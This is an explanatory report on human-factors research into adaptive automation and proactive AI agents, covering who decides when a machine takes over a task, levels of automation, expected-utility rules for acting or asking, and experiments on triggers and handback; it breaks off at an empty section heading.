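# Who should decide when an AI agent takes over a task

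## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts through other software, for example by reading mail, editing files, filling in forms or sending messages. Some agents wait until a person gives them a task. Others, called proactive agents, start or offer to start work that nobody has asked for. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked which arrangement serves people better, mostly with pilots and simulated cockpits in mind.

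Suppose a freelance translator has an agent that can see her mail and accounts, and it finds a job she delivered three weeks ago but never billed. The agent can stay silent until she asks about invoices, draft the invoice and offer to send it, or send it without asking. If it just sends the invoice, she might be glad to be spared the paperwork. But she might also have promised the client, in a phone call the agent doesn't know about, to hold the bill until the new budget year.

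The question of who should decide combines three decisions. Someone has to notice the missing invoice and propose a response, someone has to authorise sending it, and someone has to be able to stop or reverse the sending. When the agent offers to send the invoice, it has made the first decision and leaves the second to the translator. When it sends the invoice unasked, it has made both, leaving her to stop or reverse it. How useful that is depends heavily on the task. If the message sits in an outbox for ten minutes, she can cancel it, but once the client has read the bill, she can only write and apologise.

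Three terms describe who makes the first two decisions. In adaptable automation, the user decides when a task passes between person and machine. For example, the translator notices that she wants help and switches the automation on. In adaptive automation, the system decides, both spotting the occasion and acting on it. Consent-based handover splits the two decisions, because the system proposes to take the task and the person accepts or refuses. None of these definitions covers who can stop the machine afterwards. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, a paper on simulated robotic arm control, describes a system that changes the level of automation by itself but lets the operator override its choice. The system is adaptive, and it would still be adaptive without the override.

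Researchers use these terms more loosely. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, defined adaptive automation for the US Navy as automation that can turn itself on or off "with or without the explicit consent" of the person, which covers both agents that ask first and agents that don't. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, also uses the term broadly and leaves open who decides. Inagaki distinguishes "executive logic", where the machine prepares everything but a human must approve the final step, from "emergency logic", where the machine acts with no human involvement. The Aegis combat system on warships has a mode for each. In one, the weapon process runs automatically up to the fire button, which an operator has to press. In another, the system defends the ship without an operator, because there may be too little time for one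 to act. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, use the term more narrowly for systems that adjust without waiting for the person. This report uses the narrower sense from here on, although a 1990s experiment on "adaptive automation" may have had a consent button.

A user can also authorise an agent in advance. Suppose the translator told her agent in January to bill every job a week after delivery, and in March it sends an invoice without asking. She authorised the rule, but the agent decided that this job fell under it, and that decision is where the phone call about the budget year would cause trouble. A standing rule like this lets the system decide when to take over, so it counts as adaptive automation within limits the user has set.

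In this report, "takeover" means the machine taking a task from the person, and "handback" means the task returning to the person. Research on automated driving uses "takeover" for the reverse, when the driver takes control back from the car. An approval prompt is narrower than a handover because the agent already has the task and, partway through, asks permission to take one particular action.

### What researchers measure

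Experiments on takeovers nearly always measure how well people do the tasks. Researchers also measure workload, the mental effort that a person's tasks demand, because measuring performance alone isn't enough. Inagaki points out that operators can keep their performance very high for a while by working as hard as they can and neglecting whatever seems less critical.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, participants rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The researcher combines the ratings into one score, in the original version with weights that each participant sets by comparing the items in pairs. Researchers can also add a small second task, such as responding to a light, and measure how much performance on it drops. This assumes that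 people have limited attention, so the more the main task uses, the less is left for the second. Heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity can also indicate workload, and are most useful when the person mainly watches a machine and does little that an experimenter could count.

The second-task method can mislead. Morrison describes a Navy experiment in which participants kept a moving target centred while sorting signals into two classes. When the researchers made the target move faster, sorting improved and tracking did not get significantly worse. The participants had apparently switched to a way of correcting that took less effort. A change in performance on one task may therefore reflect a change of strategy without revealing the total effort.

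Situation awareness is knowing what is going on. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. The translator reaches the first level when she knows that an invoice went out, the second when she understands that it went to the client who had asked her to wait, and the third when she expects an annoyed email. An agent that reports "invoice sent" supplies only the first level.

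Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict. The screens go blank, the participant answers questions about what was happening in the simulation, and the researcher checks the answers against the simulator's record. This works better than asking people how aware they felt, since someone who has missed something doesn't know it. But SAGAT tests what people can remember once the screens are blank, and someone who knows where to look for information may not bother to remember it.

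Researchers measure trust in two ways that people often confuse. A trust scale is a questionnaire on which participants rate how much they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable." Observed reliance is how often they switch the automation on, accept its suggestions, or check the underlying data before accepting. The two measures can differ, since a person in a hurry may click yes to an agent she doesn't much trust. To learn whether the trust is deserved, researchers have to compare either measure with the machine's actual record. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, so that the person relies on the system where it is right and checks it where it may be wrong.

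Automation can improve some of these measures while worsening others. In the conventional view, described in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), more automation improves performance in routine conditions and lowers workload, but it also lowers situation awareness, and people then do worse when the automation fails and they have to step in. This last effect is part of what the field calls the out-of-the-loop problem. Christopher Wickens, who wrote that part of the article, calls this view elegant and possibly too simple. In 2010, Wickens and others reported that raising the degree of automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures, and good displays and training may explain some of the difference. Still, an experiment that reports only lower workload doesn't show how well people take over when the automation fails.

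Many of the experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a crude simulated cockpit that NASA developed, in which the participant does several jobs at once on a computer screen. In the tracking task, a target drifts and the participant pushes it back to the centre with a joystick. In the monitoring task, the participant watches a set of lights and dials and responds when one goes out of range. In the fuel task, the participant switches pumps on and off to keep tanks at the right level while fuel drains away. The full battery adds radio calls, but the Navy's researchers used variants of the other three tasks. In a typical session, the participant does all three by hand for a while, the computer takes over one, and then the participant gets it back.

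Morrison makes a useful distinction between two kinds of task. Tracking and monitoring are "stable", meaning that the right response is obvious once you see the problem. Fuel management is "dynamic", because the same reading can call for different actions at different times. Handling an invoice that may or may not be welcome is more like managing fuel than monitoring lights. But in office work, people often know things the computer doesn't, such as what was said on a phone call. In the fuel task, the computer has all the facts about the tanks, so the participant has no extra information to contribute.

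### From fixed lists to levels of automation

The first attempts to divide work between people and machines assigned each function permanently to one or the other. In 1951 a report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They were also listed as better at storing large amounts of information for long periods, which is now out of date. Machines were better at speed, force, repetition, deduction and doing many things at the same time. Designers could use the list to give each function to the better performer.

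The list did not account for changes over time. A pilot who performs a function better than the autopilot at the start of a flight may not do so after ten hours. Inagaki gives the example of steering and altitude control in an airliner. Pilots usually do both at takeoff, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent, so assigning the two functions permanently would be impractical.

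The idea of deliberately moving tasks between a person and a computer came out of a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators, William Rouse among them, at first mostly wanted to get the technology working. Then they found cases in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. Rouse later recalled asking why tasks should "be strictly allocated to only one performer" when often either could do them acceptably. By 1977 he was proposing to shift tasks from moment to moment to keep the operator's workload near some best level. This was adaptive automation, though it didn't go by that name, and it raised the question of who would decide when to shift the tasks.

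A year later, in 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the scale that most later discussions start from. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled machines for underwater work. In his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan wrote that the levels were meant to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. He also wrote that the scale was never meant to guide designers, in response to critics who complained that it didn't. The table paraphrases the simplified version that Inagaki reprints, with the invoice added.

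| Level | What the machine does | The unsent invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The translator finds the gap and bills the client herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The agent lists everything she could do about the job |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends billing today, and she does it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the invoice when she clicks yes |
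| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the invoice in ten minutes unless she clicks no |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the invoice and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the invoice and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | It sends the invoice and may or may not tell her |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the invoice whatever she does |

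From level 6, the machine no longer needs the human's approval before it acts. Suppose the translator is on a plane with her phone off. At level 5, the invoice can't go out until she lands and approves it, but at level 6 it goes out anyway because her silence counts as consent. Inagaki also draws the line between these levels, saying that the human keeps final authority up to level 5 and that designs from level 6 up break the principle, held by many in aviation, that the human must always have it. Consent-based handover is at level 5.

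The single ladder doesn't separate the three decisions, though. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much of the proposing the machine does, and the step from 5 to 6 changes who authorises. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which affects whether she can reverse an action but not who permits it. A single level also can't describe an agent that searches the accounts freely but asks before it sends anything. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Wickens, addressed this by assigning separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, likewise treats who invokes the automation and which function it takes over as separate design choices. Shneiderman (2020) objects to the ladder more fundamentally, because it presents every gain in automation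 as a loss of human control. He proposes two separate scales so that a design can aim high on both.

The Navy funded much of the early experimental work through the cockpit programme that Morrison reported on. Hancock and colleagues date the programme's start to 1980, but Morrison's 1993 report covers its third and fourth years, so it more likely began at the end of that decade. Meanwhile, researchers working on office software had met the same problem. Oppermann (1994), in *Adaptively supported adaptability*, built a spreadsheet program that could change its own menus, keyboard shortcuts and default settings to suit the user. People accepted the changes if they could control what changed and when. But making all the changes themselves was too demanding, and it worked better for the program to suggest an adaptation, explain the reason and show how to make it.

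That result concerns menus, where a bad change does little harm, so it isn't direct evidence about handing over a whole task. But it is an early and quite clean example of separating proposing from authorising. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, later described a spectrum from "adaptive" systems, which change themselves and give the user no control, to "adaptable" ones, which initiate nothing. In the middle, the user picks from the system's suggestions. They thought the right point on the spectrum depended on the software, and favoured user control for office programs but system control for teaching programs, partly because students are poor judges of what they have understood.

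The psychologist Mark Scerbo brought the terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" into research on automation, and they have since returned to AI. Fischer (2023), in *Adaptive and Adaptable Systems*, associates adaptive systems with AI that models its users and their context, and adaptable systems with tools that users can modify and extend themselves to handle situations the designers did not foresee. In 2013, well after the terms were settled, Hancock and colleagues still listed the relative merits of system-based and user-based adaptation among the field's unresolved issues.

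## Theoretical arguments about who should decide

The issue stayed unresolved partly because the two sides had different failures in mind. Those who wanted the user to decide worried about an aircraft doing something its pilot doesn't understand, while those who wanted the system to decide worried about a pilot too busy to reach for the switch.

### The case for the user

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) made the best-known case for keeping people in command. Billings argued that because human operators are responsible for whatever people and machines do together, they must be in command of the machines. In Inagaki's strict form of the resulting principle, only the human may decide how and when a function passes between person and machine. The system may propose a change and wait for approval, but it may not make the change by itself.

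Responsibility alone isn't enough to support Billings's conclusion, since an employer answers for the letters her staff send without approving each one. The argument also depends on how hard it is to follow what automation is doing. Billings studied incidents and accidents and traced the main problems in the cockpit to the automation's complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Coupling means that functions depend on one another in ways the pilot can't see, so a change to one has unexpected effects elsewhere. Autonomy matters most for takeovers. *Automation and intelligent systems* (2011) summarises Billings as saying that when a machine starts something by itself, the operator has to work out whether the behaviour is appropriate. An adaptive system that takes over a task therefore gives the person a small new job, which is to judge whether the takeover was appropriate.

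Inagaki doesn't accept the strict principle, but adds two reasons to take it seriously. First, a computer with the authority to start the automation can fail, through faulty hardware, software or data, so the operator has to keep watching it as well as doing their other work. Second, the operator may misjudge which of two nearly identical conditions set off the automation. Suppose the translator's agent bills "a week after delivery". If she counts from the day the client accepts the text, but the agent counts from the day she emailed it, the bill will surprise her even though the agent followed its rule.

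Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, generalize the worry as a trade-off between the user's workload, the system's unpredictability to the user, and the competence of the whole system, which is how well the person and the machine together cope with what comes up. For a given design, improving one of the three tends to make another worse. The translator could write detailed billing rules for every client, which makes the agent predictable but takes her an afternoon. She could let the agent judge each case, which saves the afternoon but means she won't always know what it will do. Or she could have it bill only one client who always pays the same fee, which is little work and quite predictable, but most of her invoices would still go out late.

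Miller and Parasuraman propose easing the trade-off through delegation, much as a supervisor gives work to staff. The person and the machine share a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones, and the person can hand over a task at any level of detail. Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play with a word or a gesture because the players have learned what it involves, and can give more detailed instructions when necessary. For the translator, "month-end billing" might mean listing the unbilled jobs, drafting the invoices and holding back any that look odd. A level of automation then describes the roles and permissions for particular tasks, instead of a single level for the whole agent.

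Miller and Parasuraman argue that this keeps the user's workload manageable. They built a prototype for planning the missions of uninhabited aircraft, and other work has tested delegation interfaces with users. But a playbook contains only the plays that somebody foresaw, and the user still has to notice when to call one. For example, a delegation interface won't get a job billed if the translator has forgotten about it.

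### The case for the system

Deciding when to delegate takes work, and the person has to do it when they have the least time. Rouse made this point in 1988, in a passage that Inagaki quotes, arguing that someone with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without much help. Rouse concluded that the aid would sometimes have to start the handover itself.

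*Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (Kirlik, 1993) analyses when a sensible person would leave an aid switched off. For example, people don't write a program to multiply 28 by 34 once, even though a computer multiplies far faster than they do. An experiment described in Kirlik's 1991 report on the same research prompted the analysis. Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter, looking for cargo and enemy craft, and also had to type commands to four other helicopters. An autopilot could fly the scout to any point the participant marked on a map, but it flew at no more than 75 per cent of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The designers expected people working alone to fly by hand, switch on the autopilot before typing, and take control back afterwards.

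None of the five one-person crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly ever used it, and two switched it on and off regardless of whether they were typing. In hindsight, the reason was that marking a point and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Some sessions were also emergencies in which a delay could make the crew lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

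Kirlik then modelled the choice as a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for finding the best policy when one situation leads to another at known average rates. The model has four situations, because the pilot is either typing or not and the autopilot is either on or off. Each second of autopilot flight earns one unit. Manual flight earns more or less than that, depending on the pilot's skill, but earns nothing while the pilot types. Each second spent engaging the autopilot before a typing session can carry a penalty. Kirlik assumed that typing took 10 seconds on average, that 40 seconds passed between sessions, and that switching the autopilot off took one second.

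Suppose a pilot flies 40 per cent better than the autopilot and there is no penalty for delay. Flying by hand throughout scores 1.4 units per second for four-fifths of the time, or about 1.1 per second overall. If the autopilot takes one second to engage, switching it on for typing raises the average to about 1.3. If it takes more than seven seconds, the best policy is to fly by hand throughout. When Kirlik set the penalty for delay at five units per second, switching was worthwhile only if the autopilot engaged within a second. The real autopilot took about eight seconds, so the crews who ignored the designers' plan in the emergencies may well have been right.

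Five crews is a tiny sample, and Kirlik couldn't measure the penalty for delay in the experiment. The model also calculates what a well-adapted person would do and doesn't describe how these crews decided. Still, it makes Rouse's argument precise. Handing over a task takes a fixed amount of effort, which may be more than the handover saves when the task is short.

It is less clear that this favours letting the system decide, because a faster switch would also have solved the problem. An autopilot that engaged itself whenever the pilot began to type would still have needed the pilot to enter a destination. Taking over automatically removes the effort of instructing a machine only if the machine can infer what the person wants.

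### Dividing authority by situation

Sometimes there is no time to ask the human, as in Inagaki's example of an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start slowing the aircraft.

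Inagaki built a probability model of this decision in which the engine alert may be false. The pilot may also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure, or may hesitate because the signs are unclear. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, Inagaki proved that neither full automation nor permanent pilot authority is best. The pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, but the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot may be unable to tell whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

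Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge throughout. The message "Engine failure" requires opposite actions before and after V1, and the pilot has to work out quickly which one applies. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

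Authority can also be divided by the kind of function. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information. For decisions that involve lethal force or safety, they recommend only a moderate level, with a person making the final choice, unless the automation is extremely reliable. Whether to abort a take-off is a safety decision, so on their advice the pilot should normally make it, while Inagaki would sometimes give it to the computer. They disagree about how much a person's final choice is worth when she has only a second to make it.

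Human approval may be worth less than it seems, even with more time, because a person who approves whatever the machine proposes has final authority but doesn't really exercise it. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a simulated battlefield in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some got only a list of pairings with facts such as distances, while others got recommendations. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but accuracy dropped drastically when the recommendations were wrong, which did not happen with the plain list. The drop was larger when the recommendations were right 80 per cent of the time than when they were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt them.

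In other cases, there is little doubt about what the person wants. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots responded to a ground warning by climbing, but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Some combat aircraft already have a system that pulls the plane up if the pilot doesn't respond to a ground warning.

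The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, and compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Level 6, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes it in time, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, in which the system acts and then informs the operator, gave the lowest workload. Level 5, in which the system asks for approval first, was best on neither measure. Neither measure accounts for whether the operator understands what has just happened.

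### An expected-utility rule

All these arguments involve trade-offs between drawbacks, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to weigh them explicitly. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can start something. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting or look at her calendar. It could then do nothing, ask her, or, without asking, open the calendar and fill in an appointment for her to correct and save.

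Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence the program has. Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting when she wants it, acting when she doesn't, not acting when she wants it, and not acting when she doesn't. The expected value of acting is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second, and the other two give the expected value of not acting in the same way. The program should choose whichever is higher. If waiting counts as zero, it should act when p is greater than

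cost of an unwanted action ÷ (cost of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

Asking the user is a third option. It usually does less harm than acting when she doesn't want the action, and less good when she does, because she has to stop and answer. There are therefore two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

Suppose the translator's agent has found the unbilled job, and the values on some arbitrary scale are as follows.

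| Option | Value if she wants the invoice sent | Value if she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | 10 | −20 | 30p − 20 |
| Ask her | 7 | −3 | 10p − 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best when p is below 0.30, asking is best from 0.30 to 0.85, and sending the invoice is best above 0.85. If the agent couldn't ask, it should send the invoice whenever p is above 0.67. Asking therefore replaces waiting when p is between 0.30 and 0.67, and replaces sending the invoice unasked when p is between 0.67 and 0.85.

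Now suppose that she can undo a mistaken invoice, which reduces the loss from it to 4. The expected value of sending becomes 14p − 4, which is positive when p is above about 0.29. Asking has a positive expected value only from a slightly higher p, and sending is still better there. The agent should therefore send the invoice whenever p is above about 0.29, and never ask. With these numbers, asking is never the best option if the loss from a wrong action is below about 4.3. This is a strong argument for making actions reversible, but the result is also a bit alarming, because just above the threshold about seven in ten of the agent's invoices would be ones she didn't want.

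Horvitz tested the rule where mistakes did little harm. LookOut opened a window and filled in a form, and the user decided whether to save it. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, on the principle that doing less, but correctly, is better than a precise guess that the user has to undo. Users could also set the values or the two thresholds. That makes LookOut adaptive within limits the user chose, much like the translator's standing billing rule.

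### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the agent estimates p at 0.9 for a kind of invoice that the translator wants sent only 60 per cent of the time. By its estimate, acting gains 7 on average, but it actually loses 2, whereas asking would have gained 3. LookOut learned from 500 emails that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't, and could keep learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. The translator's phone call about the budget year leaves no such trace in her mail, so more training on her inbox wouldn't help the agent account for it.

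Newer systems refine the estimate. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that separately estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she will accept it. The agent spends extra computation only on cases close to the threshold. Separating the two probabilities is useful because people turn down help they need and accept help they don't. For the same reason, learning p from clicks is risky. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, warns against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit or every dismissal as a lasting preference.

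Horvitz also recognised that the harm done by interrupting varies with what the user is doing. An unwanted window does more harm when she is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. The threshold falls when she is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. LookOut waited longer to offer help when an email was long, because Horvitz had found that people wanted to finish reading first.

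In the invoice example, though, the agent oddly needs less certainty to act alone when the translator is busier. Suppose she is working to a deadline, which makes asking her worth 5 less than usual, either 2 or −8. Asking is then never the best option, and the agent should send the invoice whenever p exceeds 0.67. Billings surely wouldn't have accepted that conclusion, though Rouse might have.

Part of the problem is that the example gives waiting a value of zero. A question about an invoice that is three weeks late can wait until the evening, when asking is no more of a burden than usual, so waiting is worth almost as much as asking under normal conditions. An agent that takes this into account will hold its question until later. This doesn't apply to an aircraft approaching V1, where the decision can't be postponed. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this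 "option value" of waiting in its account of when an agent should step in.

Another objection concerns the user's right to decide. Horvitz's rule counts acting against her wishes as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. But if she has told the agent never to bill a certain client without asking, a p of 0.99 doesn't give it permission. Even if the rule gave enormous weight to breaking her instruction, a large enough benefit could still override it. Tang and colleagues instead keep permission out of the calculation. Their agent holds a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. It first rules out any option that the record doesn't allow or that carries too great a risk of severe harm, then compares the values of the rest. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter the record. If she approves five invoices in a row, the agent may become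 more confident that she'll want the sixth, but she hasn't authorised it.

This seems right, but it doesn't help much if the user grants broad permission on the first day to make the questions stop. The record then excludes almost nothing, and the agent has to estimate p again.

The user's slow loss of awareness is harder to fit into the rule, which evaluates one decision at a time. Each takeover can be worthwhile even if a hundred of them leave her with little idea of the state of her accounts. This affects the rule's own calculation, because she can only undo mistakes she notices. If the translator catches only half the wrong invoices, at a cost of 4 each, and the other half cost the full 20, a wrong invoice costs 12 on average. Asking is then best again from 0.30 to 0.75. So a threshold that was right when she was paying attention can become wrong because the agent has been acting on it.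 Tang and colleagues' framework can represent this, since it lets each action change the user's later state and counts long-term benefits. But they offer it as a language for analysing agents, and don't assume that existing agents solve the full problem.

### Which costs present systems count

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as smart glasses and programs that watch the user's screen, should intervene. It starts from a rule close to Horvitz's: step in if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. The survey identifies two bodies of research that rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers rigorously modelled the harm of interrupting people, but the machines of the time could do little with the results. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 can act, but their designers have rediscovered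 only some of the harms of interruption.

The survey identifies four such parts: false alarms, mental load on the user, breaches of social norms, and computing. No system in the survey combines them. The first two correspond roughly to the unwanted actions and needless questions in the invoice example. Social norms matter more when other people are present, because a remark from an agent takes up everyone's attention. Whoever runs the agent pays for computing, which has little to do with whether the user wants the help. The list leaves out the user's right to decide and her gradual loss of awareness.

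Tests of these agents are also narrower than the theory. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a study of agents in group chats, recent agents often have a component that decides whether to speak, and benchmarks typically mark a single moment in each conversation as the correct time to do so. Many of those conversations are at least partly synthetic. A high score on such a test doesn't show how much harm a badly timed remark would do.

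An considers evaluation the main obstacle. Phone health apps can already learn when to prompt people, by deciding at random whether to send a prompt at a given moment and then measuring an outcome that researchers have validated. General assistance has no equivalent outcome, so developers have no agreed reward for training an agent to time its help well. Whether people accept a suggestion is easy to record but is weak evidence of whether it helped them. The smart-glasses survey proposes checking whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while continuing what they were doing.

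## Experiments in which the system takes over by itself

Laboratory researchers have found it easier than assistant designers to tell whether help was useful, because a simulated cockpit records every missed warning. Their experiments test whether people do better when a system moves tasks between person and machine by itself than when they work by hand or with fixed automation. Both comparisons are needed, because an adaptive aid that improves on working by hand might help just as much if it were left on all the time. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, therefore insist that adaptive automation must show a benefit beyond that of fixed automation.

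### What sets off a takeover

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, describe adaptive systems as running a loop. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the person, the task, the machine and the surroundings. The system uses this information to estimate the current situation, for example that the person's workload is high. It then chooses a change, such as giving the less urgent tasks to the automation, and carries it out. When the urgent task is finished, the system restores the earlier arrangement. If the estimate is wrong, the person gets the wrong help or gets it at the wrong time.

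The trigger is the condition that makes the system switch. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers by where the information comes from: the operator, the system, the environment, the task, or the time and place. Parasuraman and colleagues use an older list, which is more helpful for seeing how triggers go wrong. It includes critical events, the person's performance, bodily signals, models of the person, and combinations of these.

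An event trigger fires when something specified in advance happens. A military aircraft might switch on all its defences at the start of a particular attack sequence. Designers can fit such triggers to a mission plan, but they have to foresee the events, and the trigger does not depend on how well the person is coping. The translator's rule of billing a week after delivery is an event trigger, and her phone call with the client is an event that nobody specified.

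A performance trigger compares what the person does with some standard. By the time performance has dropped, the person is already in trouble. Scerbo, quoted by Prinzel (2003) in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, called this approach "entirely reactive". The trigger can also miss people who are keeping their performance up by working as hard as they can. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested a system that judged the quality of a controller's decisions in a simplified air traffic control task, so that support could arrive before the workload became too high. They suggested that it might be more fruitful to help controllers put information together and leave the decisions entirely to them.

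Performance is particularly hard to judge in office work. An early example is an experiment by Cristina Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). Sixty-four students planned trips with travel software and a talking "computer partner", which was really two experimenters next door playing recorded phrases and moving the mouse. If a student neither spoke nor pressed a key for 30 seconds, the partner did the next step and said what it was doing. After three minutes on one task, it stepped in every 30 seconds until the task was done.

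Students who could speak to the partner freely finished more tasks per minute than those who had to use keywords or couldn't speak to it at all. Restricting communication reduced efficiency by more than 20 per cent, although free speech helped only on the simple tasks. Every group had a partner that took over, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the takeovers helped. The trigger is also weak, because a student who is silent for 30 seconds may be stuck or just reading.

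Bodily signals are available even when the person is only watching, but they respond to things other than workload. Pupils widen slightly as workload rises, but they respond much more strongly to light. Measures can also disagree. In a simulation that Brian Hilburn reports in the same volume, air traffic controllers with heavy traffic said they had less work when aircraft manoeuvred without announcing it first, but their pupil size hinted at the opposite. A system triggered by pupil size would have stepped in at different times from one triggered by the controllers' own ratings. Feigh and colleagues note that methods for interpreting brain signals also need constant retuning for each person.

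A model-based trigger needs no sensors. The designer predicts when a typical person will be overloaded or inattentive, and the system switches at that point for everyone. This is simple, but it ignores differences between people and between one person's good and bad days.

Combining triggers can reduce false alarms. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, mentions systems that step in only when performance has dropped and a workload indicator is high. Such a system will presumably miss some people who need help but show only one sign.

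Feigh and colleagues point out that researchers have paid much less attention to when a takeover should end. This is hard to decide because the takeover changes what the system is measuring. An aid that comes on when workload is high and goes off when workload falls may switch on and off repeatedly, because the aid itself lowers the workload and switching it off raises the workload again. Experiments with short cycles of automation have found both benefits and costs. Ending a takeover without warning can also be dangerous, and Feigh and colleagues mention aviation accidents in which the autopilot disengaged when the pilots did not expect it.

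### Getting people back into the loop

To study the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Esin Kiris in 1995 had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, then made the system fail. Poor situation awareness went along with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had been taking in information passively instead of working with it. A person who has been passive has to work out what is happening before responding.

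Later work suggests that this is a general drawback of automating more. Johnson cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which statistically pooled earlier experiments. It supported the conventional view that more automation helps in routine conditions but harms situation awareness and recovery from failures.

Adaptive automation might reduce this problem by giving the task back to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the idea in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine instruments, and they had to notice when the computer missed a fault. All the groups did this poorly for the first 40 minutes with the automation.

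One group then got the engine task back for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of performance. In another group, participants got it back only if they had detected too few failures up to then. Control groups never got it back. When the computer took over again after the 10 minutes, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

The handback therefore continued to help after it ended. It also helped when it came at a fixed time for everyone, so the benefit didn't depend on a sophisticated trigger. That makes the result more useful for designers, but weaker evidence for adaptive automation as people usually imagine it, in which a machine senses what each person needs. The researchers called the fixed schedule "model-based" adaptive automation because they thought it predicted when a typical person would monitor poorly.

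### Good and bad timing

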